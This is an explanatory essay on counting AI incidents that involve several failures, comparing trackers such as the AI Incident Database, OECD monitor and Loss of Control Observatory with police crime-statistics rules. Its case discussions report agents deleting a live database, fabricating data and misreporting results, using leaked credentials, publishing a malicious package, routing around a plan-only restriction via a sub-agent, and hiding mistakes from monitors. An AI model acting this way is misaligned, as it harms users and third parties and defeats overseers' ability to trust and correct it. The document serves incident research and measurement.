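# Counting AI misbehaviour incidents when one episode involves several failures

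## What incident trackers count, and why one episode can give several totals

An AI incident tracker is a database, registry or monitoring project that records cases where an AI system did harm, came close to it, or acted against its users' wishes. Newspapers and policy reports quote the totals as a sign of how often AI goes wrong. Most trackers count incidents, where an incident is one connected episode that gets one record. Counting is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software, because an agent can go wrong in several ways during a single episode. Each distinct kind of misbehaviour within an incident is a failure, and an incident with two or more failures is a compound incident. Two trackers can record the same facts about a compound incident and still add different numbers to their totals.

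In a well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people building software companies. The project was under a code freeze, which meant the agent had to leave the live system alone, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion is the best supported of the three acts in the case because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it and called it unacceptable.

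The evidence for invented data comes from Lemkin alone. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin complained on 18 July, before discovering the deletion, that the agent had spent the day hiding bugs behind fake data and reports. Lemkin also complained that it had misreported a unit test (an automated check on one piece of code). In a later video, Lemkin described a database of 4,000 records about nonexistent people.

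The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a database, was impossible. Lemkin tried it and it worked. The agent's statement was false, but nobody has shown that it was deceitful. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known what recovery options existed.

Counts based only on a tracker's summary may be unreliable, because details in the summary can conflict with other accounts. According to the AI-written text of *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's news monitor, the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, and the result was "permanent data loss". By Lemkin's account, the fake data began to appear before the deletion, and the database was recovered.

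The AI Incident Database, a long-running public archive, records the case as *Incident 1152*. The entry describes all three acts and has five news articles attached, so the episode can be counted in four ways.

| Counting rule | Total | What goes into the tally |
|---|---|---|
| One per incident | 1 | The whole episode, as a single record |
| One for the worst failure | 1 | The unauthorised deletion, and nothing else |
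| One per failure | 3 | The unauthorised deletion, the invented data, the false statement about recovery |
| One per published report | 5 | The five articles attached to Incident 1152 |

The two rules that give a total of 1 record different information. A plain incident count doesn't specify the type of failure, while a count of worst failures records the case as destructive action. A table of failure types built from the second count would therefore show no fabrication or false statements from Replit. Similarly, the AI Incident Database displays a machine-assigned risk category beside its own description of the case, Incident 1152. That category is "lack of capability or robustness", which doesn't indicate the invented data or the bad advice.

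The figure of 3 also depends on judgement. One careful coder might count breaking the freeze and losing the data as separate failures, while another might count the fake records and the false advice as one.

Part of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour or goals differ from what its users or developers intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Deception is misleading a person or another AI system with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

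By these definitions, the Replit deletion is misaligned behaviour, whatever caused it. The false statement about the rollback is deception only if it served some goal of the agent's, and an ordinary error would look the same from outside. The fake test results resemble reward hacking, but the published accounts do not show what the agent was optimising for. Published totals can blur these distinctions further. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count "scheming-related" incidents, a category that includes misalignment without concealment, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

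Police forces faced the same counting problem long before AI developers did. Police-recorded crime statistics count the offences known to the police, based on records of calls, complaints and investigations, whatever a court later decides. In the United States of the 1920s, nobody could simply add up the states' figures, because state criminal codes defined crimes differently and some departments falsified their figures to make crime look lower. The police chiefs' association published standard definitions in 1929. The Congressional Research Service's *How Crime in the United States Is Measured* (2008) explains that each police agency must first classify an offence, by translating its local name into the national definition, and then score, or count, it. Without shared scoring rules, two honest departments could report different totals for identical events. Under these rules, for example,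 an attempted car theft counts as a car theft. There are also rules for events that contain several crimes. The FBI's older Summary Reporting System kept only the most serious offence, under its hierarchy rule, while its successor, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), records up to ten.

AI incident trackers have no shared manual of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. Each tracker has its own rules for questions like these.

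### The main trackers

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors also search for cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes an incident from the reports about it. Reports are evidence, so editors add a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same event to the existing record. Like police figures, the records are made before anyone has ruled on the facts. The editors collect public allegations of harm or near harm and do not decide whether each one is true.

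Much of the database has little to do with misalignment, because it covers harm that people do with AI as well as harm from AI systems going wrong. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into themes. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents. Only 11 fell under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those were attacks by people. The editors' guide also generally excludes errors that stay inside testing, where developers catch a good deal of agent misbehaviour.

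In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697. The database may have slightly fewer live records than that, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses large language models to re-label the AI Incident Database's cases, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice. For each case, the model chooses a single category within each classification scheme and rates ten types of harm for severity. Scoring every category for relevance would suit compound incidents better, but MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions this only as future work. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a survey of sources on AI security, gives the tracker's March 2026 figures as 5,499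 reports for 1,366 incidents. That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports as incidents would overstate the total about fourfold.

The OECD's monitor uses only news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event into a cluster, and language models then class each cluster as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly have followed) or neither. Anyone quoting the monitor needs to check whether the figure includes hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for April 2026, so including hazards raises the total by more than half.

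Stricter rules give a much lower total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) took the monitor's records from January 2016 to September 2026, kept those in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged those that duplicated cases in two other databases. This left 6,129 incidents. An OECD page whose newest entry was dated 5 December 2026 showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

News clusters also produce odd units. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the Loss of Control Observatory with UK government funding. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets in several countries covered the July rise, including The News International in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The OECD's monitor picked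 up the coverage and recorded the 306 incidents as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

The Observatory gets its cases from users rather than journalists. In the prototype that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, between October 2025 and March 2026 software collected 3.4 million X posts that mentioned AI and included an image or a shared link to an AI conversation. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger model scored each of those out of 9 for evidence of scheming. The researchers merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, which left 698 incidents. This method catches small episodes that newspapers wouldn't print. It also depends on what people choose to post and on screenshots that could be fake, although the scoring instructions are meant to exclude those.

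Two collections deal specifically with agents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of public source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and ended with 487 records. Each record can have several mechanism codes, which makes this the tracker in the group best suited to compound incidents. But some records are software vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations rather than events, and only 92 of the 487 are safety failures that no attacker set off. The Replit incident, which has a single record (AIR-2025-0061), is in substance one of these.

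METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases in June 2026. METR scores each case separately for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception. Most of the cases are compound incidents, with 25 of the 44 involving both. The proportion may not hold for agents in general, because METR picked 18 of the cases as the most interesting of a larger number from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

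Another 24 of METR's cases came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (reports published alongside new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Developers' disclosures are therefore both a record of incidents and a source for other trackers, and they can draw on internal logs that no outsider sees. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses several cases from the summer of 2026, all of which became public through reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute. Companies mostly choose what to publish and how to divide it up. The law requires reports only in narrower cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers some deception of the developer but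 would not cover an ordinary deleted database.

| Tracker | Source of reports | What one entry is | Can an entry carry several failure labels? | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research, much of it news | One harmful or nearly harmful event, with its reports attached | The description can name several; labels come from optional schemes | Numbering had reached 1697 (September 2026) |
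| OECD monitor | News articles | A cluster of articles about one happening | Several types of harm, but no list of failures | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (late 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | One incident from that database | No; one category per scheme, plus ten harm ratings | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with evidence of an AI conversation | One incident, after merging duplicate posts | It gives scores, including one for scheming and one for harm | 1,664 incidents in 2026 (August 2026) |
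| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Yes, several mechanism codes | 487 records (September 2026) |
| METR's list | METR's tests, company publications, private reports from companies | One episode with enough detail to grade | Two scores, for overreach and deception | 44 incidents (June 2026) |
| Developers' disclosures | Companies' own tests and logs | No common unit | Varies; most are narrative accounts | No overall total |

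### What a count is for

People use these totals to find out how often agents misbehave, which failures are common, and how bad the worst cases are. These questions may need different counts.

Counting incidents makes sense for measuring how often agents misbehave, since a task that goes wrong in three ways is still one task gone wrong. The count also needs a denominator, the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened, and public trackers rarely have one. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot supply failure rates. A tracker's growth may also reflect its editors' habits. Atherton warns, for example, that a cluster of Kosovo incidents in the summer of 2026 came partly from a decision to go back through local coverage there. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked their rising numbers against the volume of posts. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over their study period,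 while posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, so extra posting alone does not explain the rise, though heavier use of agents might. None of these figures include unreported incidents.

To show which failures are common, a tracker has to record every failure in each incident. If it records only the worst one, it misses any less serious failures that occurred alongside it, such as the invented data in the Replit case. Its count of how often agents fabricate results would then be too low, and the undercount would be largest for failures that tend to accompany worse ones.

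One grade per incident may be enough to show how severe the worst cases are. Of the Observatory's first 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code that an agent had submitted, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer by name. The scores combine the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so they rank cases only roughly. Human graders do not agree closely on severity either. When two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents for MIT, their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

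## Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins

Before editors can count incidents, they have to decide which acts belong together. Suppose an agent deletes data, invents replacements and then lies about both. Editors who file all three acts together record one incident and one worst failure, while those who file the lie separately record two of each. The total number of failures is three either way. The boundary therefore matters most for trackers that publish incident totals or keep only the worst failure in each incident.

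### The police definition

The FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025) defines an incident as one or more offences that a single offender, or a group acting in concert, commits at the same time and place. Police also needed this test under the older Summary Reporting System, because the hierarchy rule applied only to crimes within one incident.

Offenders act in concert when each of them commits, or helps to commit, every offence. The FBI illustrates this with two versions of a bar robbery. In the first, one of two robbers begins to rape a victim. The other tells him to stop but keeps displaying a gun, which prevents anyone from helping the victim. Police record one incident with two offences, because the second robber helped the rapist without wanting to. In the other version, one robber rapes a customer in the rest room without his partner's knowledge,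 and police record two incidents with one offence each.

The time and place condition allows insignificant gaps between offences, which normally means that they happen over an unbroken period at the same or adjoining locations. A bank robber who hits a teller with a gun and then steals a car from the kerb outside has committed three offences in one incident. If the robber stole the car a week later in another town, the theft would be a second incident.

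Crimes that by their nature continue over time are also an exception. In the FBI's example, a bank's computer programmer embezzles $70,000 over 18 months, and police record a single incident of embezzlement. The exception applies only if the police judge that the activity was a single criminal transaction. The manual states that instructions cannot cover every situation. An earlier edition, the FBI's *National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2015), told agencies to use their "best judgment" about how many incidents there were.

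### Applying the definition to agents

Every part of the police definition is harder to apply to AI agents. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) collected agent cases that became public between February and September 2026 and analysed them with theories from criminology. The definition doesn't give clear answers in several of these cases.

The first difficulty is deciding who counts as "the same offender", because one agent can start others. An Anthropic employee's agent started several sub-agents with outdated instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted other jobs, probably by accident. If the parent agent didn't know about the deletion, it resembles the robber who stayed in the bar, and the deletion looks like the sub-agent's own incident. But the parent also made the deletion possible by starting the sub-agent. The police example of help without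 consent doesn't settle this case, because that robber knew about the rape and objected to it.

For agents, whether one helped another is a better test than what it knew. Investigators can often use logs to see which agent started which, and what instructions, files or permissions it passed on. Evidence of what an agent knew usually comes from its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, and Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that traces can misrepresent why a model acted. Some cases are clear under either test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found one in which Google's Gemini was running in a mode that allowed it only to plan. It reportedly started a second agent with permission to edit files, which then made the changes Gemini was not allowed to make.

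An agent may also lose access to its earlier work. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a task exceeds that limit, the model writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model put instructions to conceal mistakes in these summaries. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". The model often followed these instructions in later contexts.

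It seems wrong to count the original mistake and the later concealment as two incidents by two agents just because they happened in different contexts. The note carries a plan from one stage of the task to the next, much as memory does for a person, so contexts that continue the same task should count as one agent.

Knowing whether failures happened in the same place helps very little in deciding whether they belong to one incident. In a security exercise for Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use a payment company's credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI, the public index of Python software packages, had not blocked. It then published three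 versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The model ran on one computer but reached at least three systems, so all of this could count as happening in one place or in several. Splitting the case by system would break up a chain in which each step made the next one possible. The task connects these steps, so it is a better substitute for place than any location on a network.

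"The same time" is easier to apply while the agent is working. The four Anthropic cases in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection each involved one copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. That is longer than a typical robbery, but it can still be one unbroken period.

Concealment is harder to count because it may happen long after the act it hides. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Someone challenged the agent within a few days, and it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If the challenge had come two months later, the editing would have been a new incident under a strict reading of "the same time", even though the agent would have been hiding the same act.

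The embezzlement exception only partly solves this. It fits a case from the Observatory in which the chatbot Grok spent months inventing review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that were supposedly handling a user's suggested edits. That was one continuing deception, like the programmer's thefts. The exception doesn't cover a deletion followed by a lie, because the deletion is over before the lie begins, so a tracker needs a separate rule for concealment.

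The police manual also covers people who act against each other. A husband beats his wife, and she shoots and kills him in self-defence. The FBI treats this as two incidents, because the husband cannot have acted in concert with his wife in his own killing. By the same reasoning, if two agents attacked each other's work on a shared project, that would count as two incidents, even if both attacks happened within a minute on one computer.

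### The units that AI researchers use

The AI Incident Database and Lemieux and Abouzeid both define an incident, and they mean different things by it.

| Source | Unit | Meaning | Does it add to the incident total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor | Incident | An event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Yes |
| | Report | A source document about an incident | No |
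| | Issue | An alleged harm that has not yet happened or come to light | No |
| | Variant | A separate event with the same system, and similar causes and harms, as a known incident | Only if editors give it a full record |
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | Incident | One departure from a particular norm, by one agent or one coordinated group | Yes |
| | Episode | A repetition or continuation of that departure | No |
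| | Evaluation run | One execution of a task in a test | No |
| | Behavioural event | One action within an incident | No |
| | Complex | Several incidents that share an organisation, a setting and a chronology | No, but each incident in it does |

The database's main test is whether two reports concern the same underlying event, so editors add a regulator's later notice to the existing record. This works well when people and institutions are responding to an incident. It is less clear what editors should do when the later development is another act by the AI system, such as lying about the original damage.

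Under the guide, editors create a new incident when an event is distinct from a known one and differs meaningfully in its mechanism or harm. The guide doesn't tie the boundary to the number of failures. The Replit case has one record, although it involved a deletion and a fabrication, which differ in both mechanism and harm. An editor would have grounds for a second record only if they saw the two as distinct events.

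Atherton and McGregor also allow separate records for a campaign and a smaller event within it if the smaller event has its own date, victim, mechanism or consequence. This makes the smaller event easy to find, but the database's total includes it twice. Editors are supposed to link the two records as related incidents and avoid creating a record for every post or transaction. Anyone counting incidents from the database should check those links and decide whether to count the campaign or the smaller event.

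*Deviant Machines* raises a different problem because its definition ties each incident to one norm. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "norm" to mean a rule held by a particular audience, such as the user who set the task, the developer, or a third party whose systems the agent touched. Under a literal reading of the definition, an agent that breaks two norms has caused two incidents, so even a single act could count twice. For example, an agent that logs in with someone else's leaked key breaks the key owner's rules and probably its developer's policy too.

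One of their cases tests this reading. In May 2026, someone asked an internal OpenAI model for data on county earnings. The model tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked API keys (codes that give access to a service), and logged in with one. It still failed to get the data, then supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

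The model crossed a boundary to get the data and then deceived the person who had asked for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid nevertheless put the whole case in one row of their table of evidence, labelled "Leaked API key; fabricated data". In a later table, which sorts the cases by type, they split this one into two entries. The search for keys is listed under boundary crossing, with any harm falling on third parties, and the nine values are listed under fabrication, with the harm falling on the person or organisation the model was working for.

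The paper reports 18 coded incidents, but its table of evidence has 16 rows. One row covers four incidents at Anthropic, and another covers three attempts to probe public data providers for weaknesses. If every other row holds just one incident, the total is already 21. A supplementary inventory gives each incident an identifier, and anyone reusing the figure of 18 would need it to see which cases are grouped together.

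The choice of unit can change the numbers much more than this. The UK AI Security Institute's tests take up one row in the table, but they involved 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

Norms are better for separating failures than for separating incidents. The earnings case would then be one incident with at least two failures, and the record would show that the invented data followed from the failed search. Recording the failures as two unlinked incidents would lose that connection.

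### How the Observatory groups posts

Researchers at the Loss of Control Observatory start with millions of short posts rather than a detailed case file, and have to work out which posts describe the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced the posts to incidents in six steps.

| Step | What happened | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
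| First screening | A cheap language model discarded posts with little sign of scheming, under instructions to keep borderline cases | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post, and the researchers kept those with 5 or more out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Text similarity | Software grouped posts with similar wording | 809 groups |
| Product and action | Software merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of act | 690 groups |
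| Review | A check of every group with three or more posts led to some splits and one merger | 698 incidents |

The first three steps decide which posts are worth counting. The last three decide how many incidents those posts describe.

The text comparison uses a summary of one or two sentences that the scoring model writes for each post. The software turns each summary into a list of weights, one for every word or two-word phrase, with higher weights for terms that are rare in the other summaries. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of summaries, which is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|) for lists of weights *a* and *b*. The result is 0 when two summaries share no terms and 1 when their weights are in identical proportions.

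The software groups posts if their average similarity is at least 0.45. In a simplified example, two summaries have four equally weighted terms each. If they share two terms, their similarity is 0.5 and the software groups them. If they share only one, their similarity is 0.25 and the software keeps them separate.

The next step is meant to catch posts that describe one event in different words. The software looks for 20 product and company names, such as Claude, Replit and OpenClaw (an open-source framework for running agents). It also looks for a short list of actions, such as deleting data, fabricating, lying and bypassing a restriction. It merges two groups if they meet three conditions:

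1. They share at least one pairing of a product with an action, such as Claude with deleting data.
2. All their posts fall within 60 days.
3. Their average text similarity is at least 0.15.

The third condition is weak. The two summaries that shared one term in four would pass it easily.

### Why compound incidents are hard to group

Matching on actions works best when each incident involves one kind of misbehaviour. One post about the Replit case might mention only the deleted database, while another mentions only the invented records. The software then pairs Replit with deleting data in the first post and with fabricating in the second. The second merging rule cannot join the posts because they share a product but no action. Unless their wording is similar enough for the first rule to join them, the software counts the incident twice.

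A third post that mentions both the deletion and the invented records might correct the count. It can merge with each of the other two, and the software then puts all three in one group. A compound incident may therefore count once or twice depending on whether anyone happened to post a full account of it.

Compound incidents can also cause the opposite error, a false merger, because each extra action gives a group another way to match an unrelated one. Suppose, for illustration, that each action appears in 10% of the other groups about Claude, independently of the other actions. A Claude incident with one action then matches 10% of those groups, and an incident with three actions matches about 27% (1 − 0.9³). A match still has to pass the tests for dates and wording.

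False mergers can spread. If the software joins group A to group B, and B to C, all three become one incident, even if A and C have little in common. The 60-day limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to pairs that are joined directly. Posts from day 1, day 50 and day 100 can form a single group spanning 99 days, since neither gap between consecutive posts is longer than 60 days.

In a case involving Claude, the software combined six posts about deleted data, published between late December 2025 and early March 2026. The posts described six different users' losses, including a mobile app's directory, a database and a folder of downloads, so the review was clearly right to split them into six incidents.

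### What the corrections show about the rules

In the matplotlib case, which involved an OpenClaw agent, the software made the opposite error and still counted one incident as two after both automatic steps. Some posts emphasised that the agent resubmitted its rejected code under a different persona, while others emphasised its blog post about the maintainer. All six posts appeared within three days and concerned the same agent and maintainer. However, the list of actions has no label for publicly attacking someone, so the two sets of posts had little chance of matching. The review merged the two incidents.

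The review caught the error because the case had attracted enough posts. It covered only groups of three or more, so a less famous compound incident with two posts, each about a different failure, would still have been counted as two incidents.

The correction to a group of Replit posts is less convincing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its five posts as follows:

| Date of post | Subject |
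|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | The deletion of a live database during a code freeze |
| 2 December 2025 | A round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents |
| 21 December 2025 | A later report of the database deletion |
| 29 December 2025 | A separate case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase and lied about it |
| 22 January 2026 | A follow-up report of the wiped codebase |

The review split these into five incidents because the posts spanned 93 days. But the researchers described the first and third posts as concerning one event, and the last two as concerning another. The round-up is a report about several events and should not count as an incident. That leaves two incidents instead of five, which would lower the total from 698 to 695.

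The database deletion also happened in July 2025, about three months before the collection period began. The software dates incidents by the posts about them, so an old event can be counted as a new one when somebody mentions it again. The Observatory's 60-day limit has the same weakness because it measures the time between posts, not the time between the events themselves, which is what police use for offences. A long gap between posts may only mean that people were still discussing the same event.

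The review seems to have followed this reasoning in another case. It kept eleven posts about Claude wiping a user's home directory together as one viral incident, although they were spread over 90 days. That may well be correct, but the Replit posts were split partly because they covered a similar span. The researchers list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", which suggests that a language model did at least some of this checking.

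The published group sizes put a rough limit on how far mistaken mergers could have lowered the count. Merging reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents, removing 197 entries. The matplotlib case and the eight viral incidents that the researchers list account for 152 of these. The other 45 came mostly or entirely from pairs of posts that nobody reviewed. Even if all those mergers were wrong, the total would rise only to 743.

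The number of duplicates that the software failed to merge has no similar limit, since any two of the 698 incidents could in principle be the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say only that the true number of unique incidents could be slightly higher or lower than theirs. For compound incidents, missed duplicates are probably the more worrying error, because they inflate the count and the review was not designed to look for them among single posts.

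### A proposed boundary test

The following test is a proposal, and no tracker is known to use it. It keeps the useful parts of the police definition and replaces place with task. Two acts belong to the same incident if they meet all three conditions:

1. **Same agents.** One agent carried out both acts, or a group of agents that helped each other did. Sub-agents and later contexts that continue the work count as part of the group.
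2. **Same task.** Both acts happened while the agents were working on one assignment.
3. **Causal link.** One act led to the other, or a chain of events within the task connects them. The chain can include other people's reactions, such as a maintainer's rejection of some code.

Later concealment is an exception to the second condition. If the same agents hide or lie about an earlier act, the concealment counts as part of the original incident, even if the task is over and no matter how much time has passed.

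| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agent and the matplotlib maintainer | One incident | The resubmission and the blog post both followed from the rejected code |
| Leaked key and invented earnings data | One incident | The model invented the values after failing to get real ones |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package | One incident | Each step made the next one possible |
| Six deletions by Claude for different users | Six incidents | The agents and tasks were different |
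| Replit's deletion and invented data | Doubtful | No published evidence links the two acts |

The Replit case is hard to classify because, by Lemkin's account, the fake data came first, so it cannot have been an attempt to hide the deletion. The agent's trouble with the code might have caused both acts, but the public accounts do not establish this. Applied strictly, the test gives two incidents, though most people would probably call it one.

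A sensible default is to record acts as one incident when they share an agent and a task but the causal link between them is unknown. Editors should mark the link as unknown and date each failure separately, so that someone can split the record later. Joining two records is harder, because a reader must first notice that they describe the same episode.

Tasks can be hard to identify too. Some agents may work for months under standing instructions, such as managing a person's email. If all of that is one task, a deleted message in March and an unauthorised purchase in June meet the second condition, and whether they count as one incident depends entirely on the causal link. Editors could instead treat the user's most recent specific request as the task, but an agent that acts without being asked may have no such request.

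The exception for concealment may also not apply when a different agent does the concealing. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a constructed scenario in which Claude models working as judges knowingly gave false labels to protect behaviour they treated as morally important. The judges had a different task from the models they were judging, and the two groups may not have cooperated. This case would be better recorded as two linked incidents, because a reader of a single record could easily blame the judged models for the judges' false labels.

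Including late concealment in an incident can change old totals. OpenAI's monitor caught the concealment instructions in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries six weeks after they began, and it was checking only 20% of samples. If a tracker had already recorded one of the original mistakes, its editors would need to reopen that record and add the concealment as another failure, under the date it happened. The number of incidents would stay the same, but the number of failures would rise for a month whose figures had already been published.

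## Counting many agents and repeated acts

Even after editors decide where an incident begins and ends, it may contain hundreds of agents and thousands of near-identical acts. The numbers of agents, acts and kinds of failure are separate quantities. If one agent sends 700 false messages, the incident has one agent, 700 acts and one kind of failure. If 700 agents send one false message each, only the number of agents changes, but the problem is probably much more widespread. The number of people or organisations affected can vary independently of all three. Crime statisticians have a different rule for each of these quantities.

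### Victims, operations and offenders in police records

In NIBRS, the rule for counting offences depends on the type of crime. *Animal Cruelty and Cyber-Based Crimes in NIBRS* sets out the rules:

| Type of crime | What police count |
|---|---|
| Against a person, such as assault | One offence for each victim |
| Against property, such as burglary or robbery | One offence for each distinct operation |
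| Theft of a motor vehicle | One offence for each stolen vehicle |
| Against society, such as a drug offence | One offence each |

Under the second rule, many losses can count as a single offence. In one of the FBI's bar robbery examples, two robbers take money from the bartender and then money and jewellery from three customers, and police record one robbery.

Police number and describe each offender in a separate part of the record. A robbery by two people counts as one robbery. The FBI treats everyone who acted in concert as having committed every offence in the incident, so arresting any one of them clears all the offences.

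Even with these rules, the same records can give several totals. Suppose two people assault three strangers in a car park and then steal two cars. By the definitions in Beyond 20/20's *Difference between number of crimes, number of offenses and number of incidents*, a help page for crime-statistics software, this is one incident with two offences (assault and car theft) and five crimes (three victims plus two vehicles). The number of offenders doesn't affect any of these totals. If police multiplied the five crimes by the two offenders, they would record ten crimes, and recorded crime could rise just because people had started offending in larger groups.

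NIBRS also has fields for quantities that don't add to the number of offences. If a thief breaks into 12 units at a storage facility, police record one burglary and enter 12 as the number of premises. The older Summary system would count 12 burglaries, and Beyond 20/20 warns that Summary burglary totals are normally higher for this reason. Because police record the number of premises in NIBRS, statisticians can calculate the total either way.

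For some offences, repetition is part of the definition. A panel of the US National Academies proposed defining stalking and harassment as a "course of conduct", meaning two or more acts with a continuing purpose. Fifty threatening messages to one person would then be one offence. According to the National Academies' *Coverage of Recommended Crime Classification in Current Crime Statistics*, NIBRS probably doesn't count these offences that way.

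AI trackers could borrow the idea of a distinct operation. Under that rule, the Replit agent's deletion would count as one act of destruction, even though it affected records on more than 1,200 executives. A rule for deception might count each person the agent misled. No tracker has an agreed list of which rule applies to which failure, so any total needs a note explaining what the editors counted as one act.

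### Long series of similar crimes

Victim surveys ask a sample of people about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to the police. Some people describe so many similar crimes that they can't tell them apart. Statisticians then have to decide how much one person's answer should add to the national total.

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which has the latest US figures, reports 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. It also reports that 1.45% of people, or 14.5 per 1,000, experienced at least one, so victims experienced an average of 1.6 violent crimes each. A rule for counting repeated crimes can change the victimisation rate but not the share of people who were victims, because that share counts each victim once.

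The US survey calls a long run of similar crimes a series victimisation. Government reports on violence used to exclude these series. Planty and Strom (2007), in *Understanding the Role of Repeat Victims*, found that high-volume repeat victims could significantly change the estimated amount of violence and its distribution. The survey now counts up to 10 crimes per series in each six-month period, based on the victim's report. Someone assaulted every week would add at most 20 assaults a year, before statisticians scale the sample up to the whole population.

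Excluding long series was a poor rule because they are not spread evenly across types of violence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Methods for Counting High-Frequency Repeat Victimizations in the National Crime Victimization Survey*, the violent series mostly involved violence at work, violence at school, or attacks on women by their partners. Leaving them out made those problems look smaller relative to other violence.

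The Crime Survey for England and Wales had a stricter limit. From 1981 it counted no more than five crimes in a series, so the same weekly assaults would have added five a year. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, explains that the cap kept the figures stable. A few victims account for a large share of some crimes, so without the cap the national estimate can jump or fall depending on whether the year's sample includes them.

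Sylvia Walby, Jude Towers and Brian Francis at Lancaster University argued that this stability sacrificed accuracy. They removed the cap and used three-year moving averages to smooth the results. With these changes, their paper *A new methodology to measure repeat attacks* concluded that the fall in violent crime had stopped, and that violence against women and violence by domestic perpetrators explained the difference from the official figures.

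After a review and a public consultation, the ONS replaced the fixed cap in January 2019. The new cap is the 98th percentile of the number of incidents in a series, calculated separately for each type of crime from three years of data. For example, if 98% of the victims in a category report 12 incidents or fewer, the survey counts longer series as 12. The cap never goes below five, and for violence it has ranged from 9 to 20.

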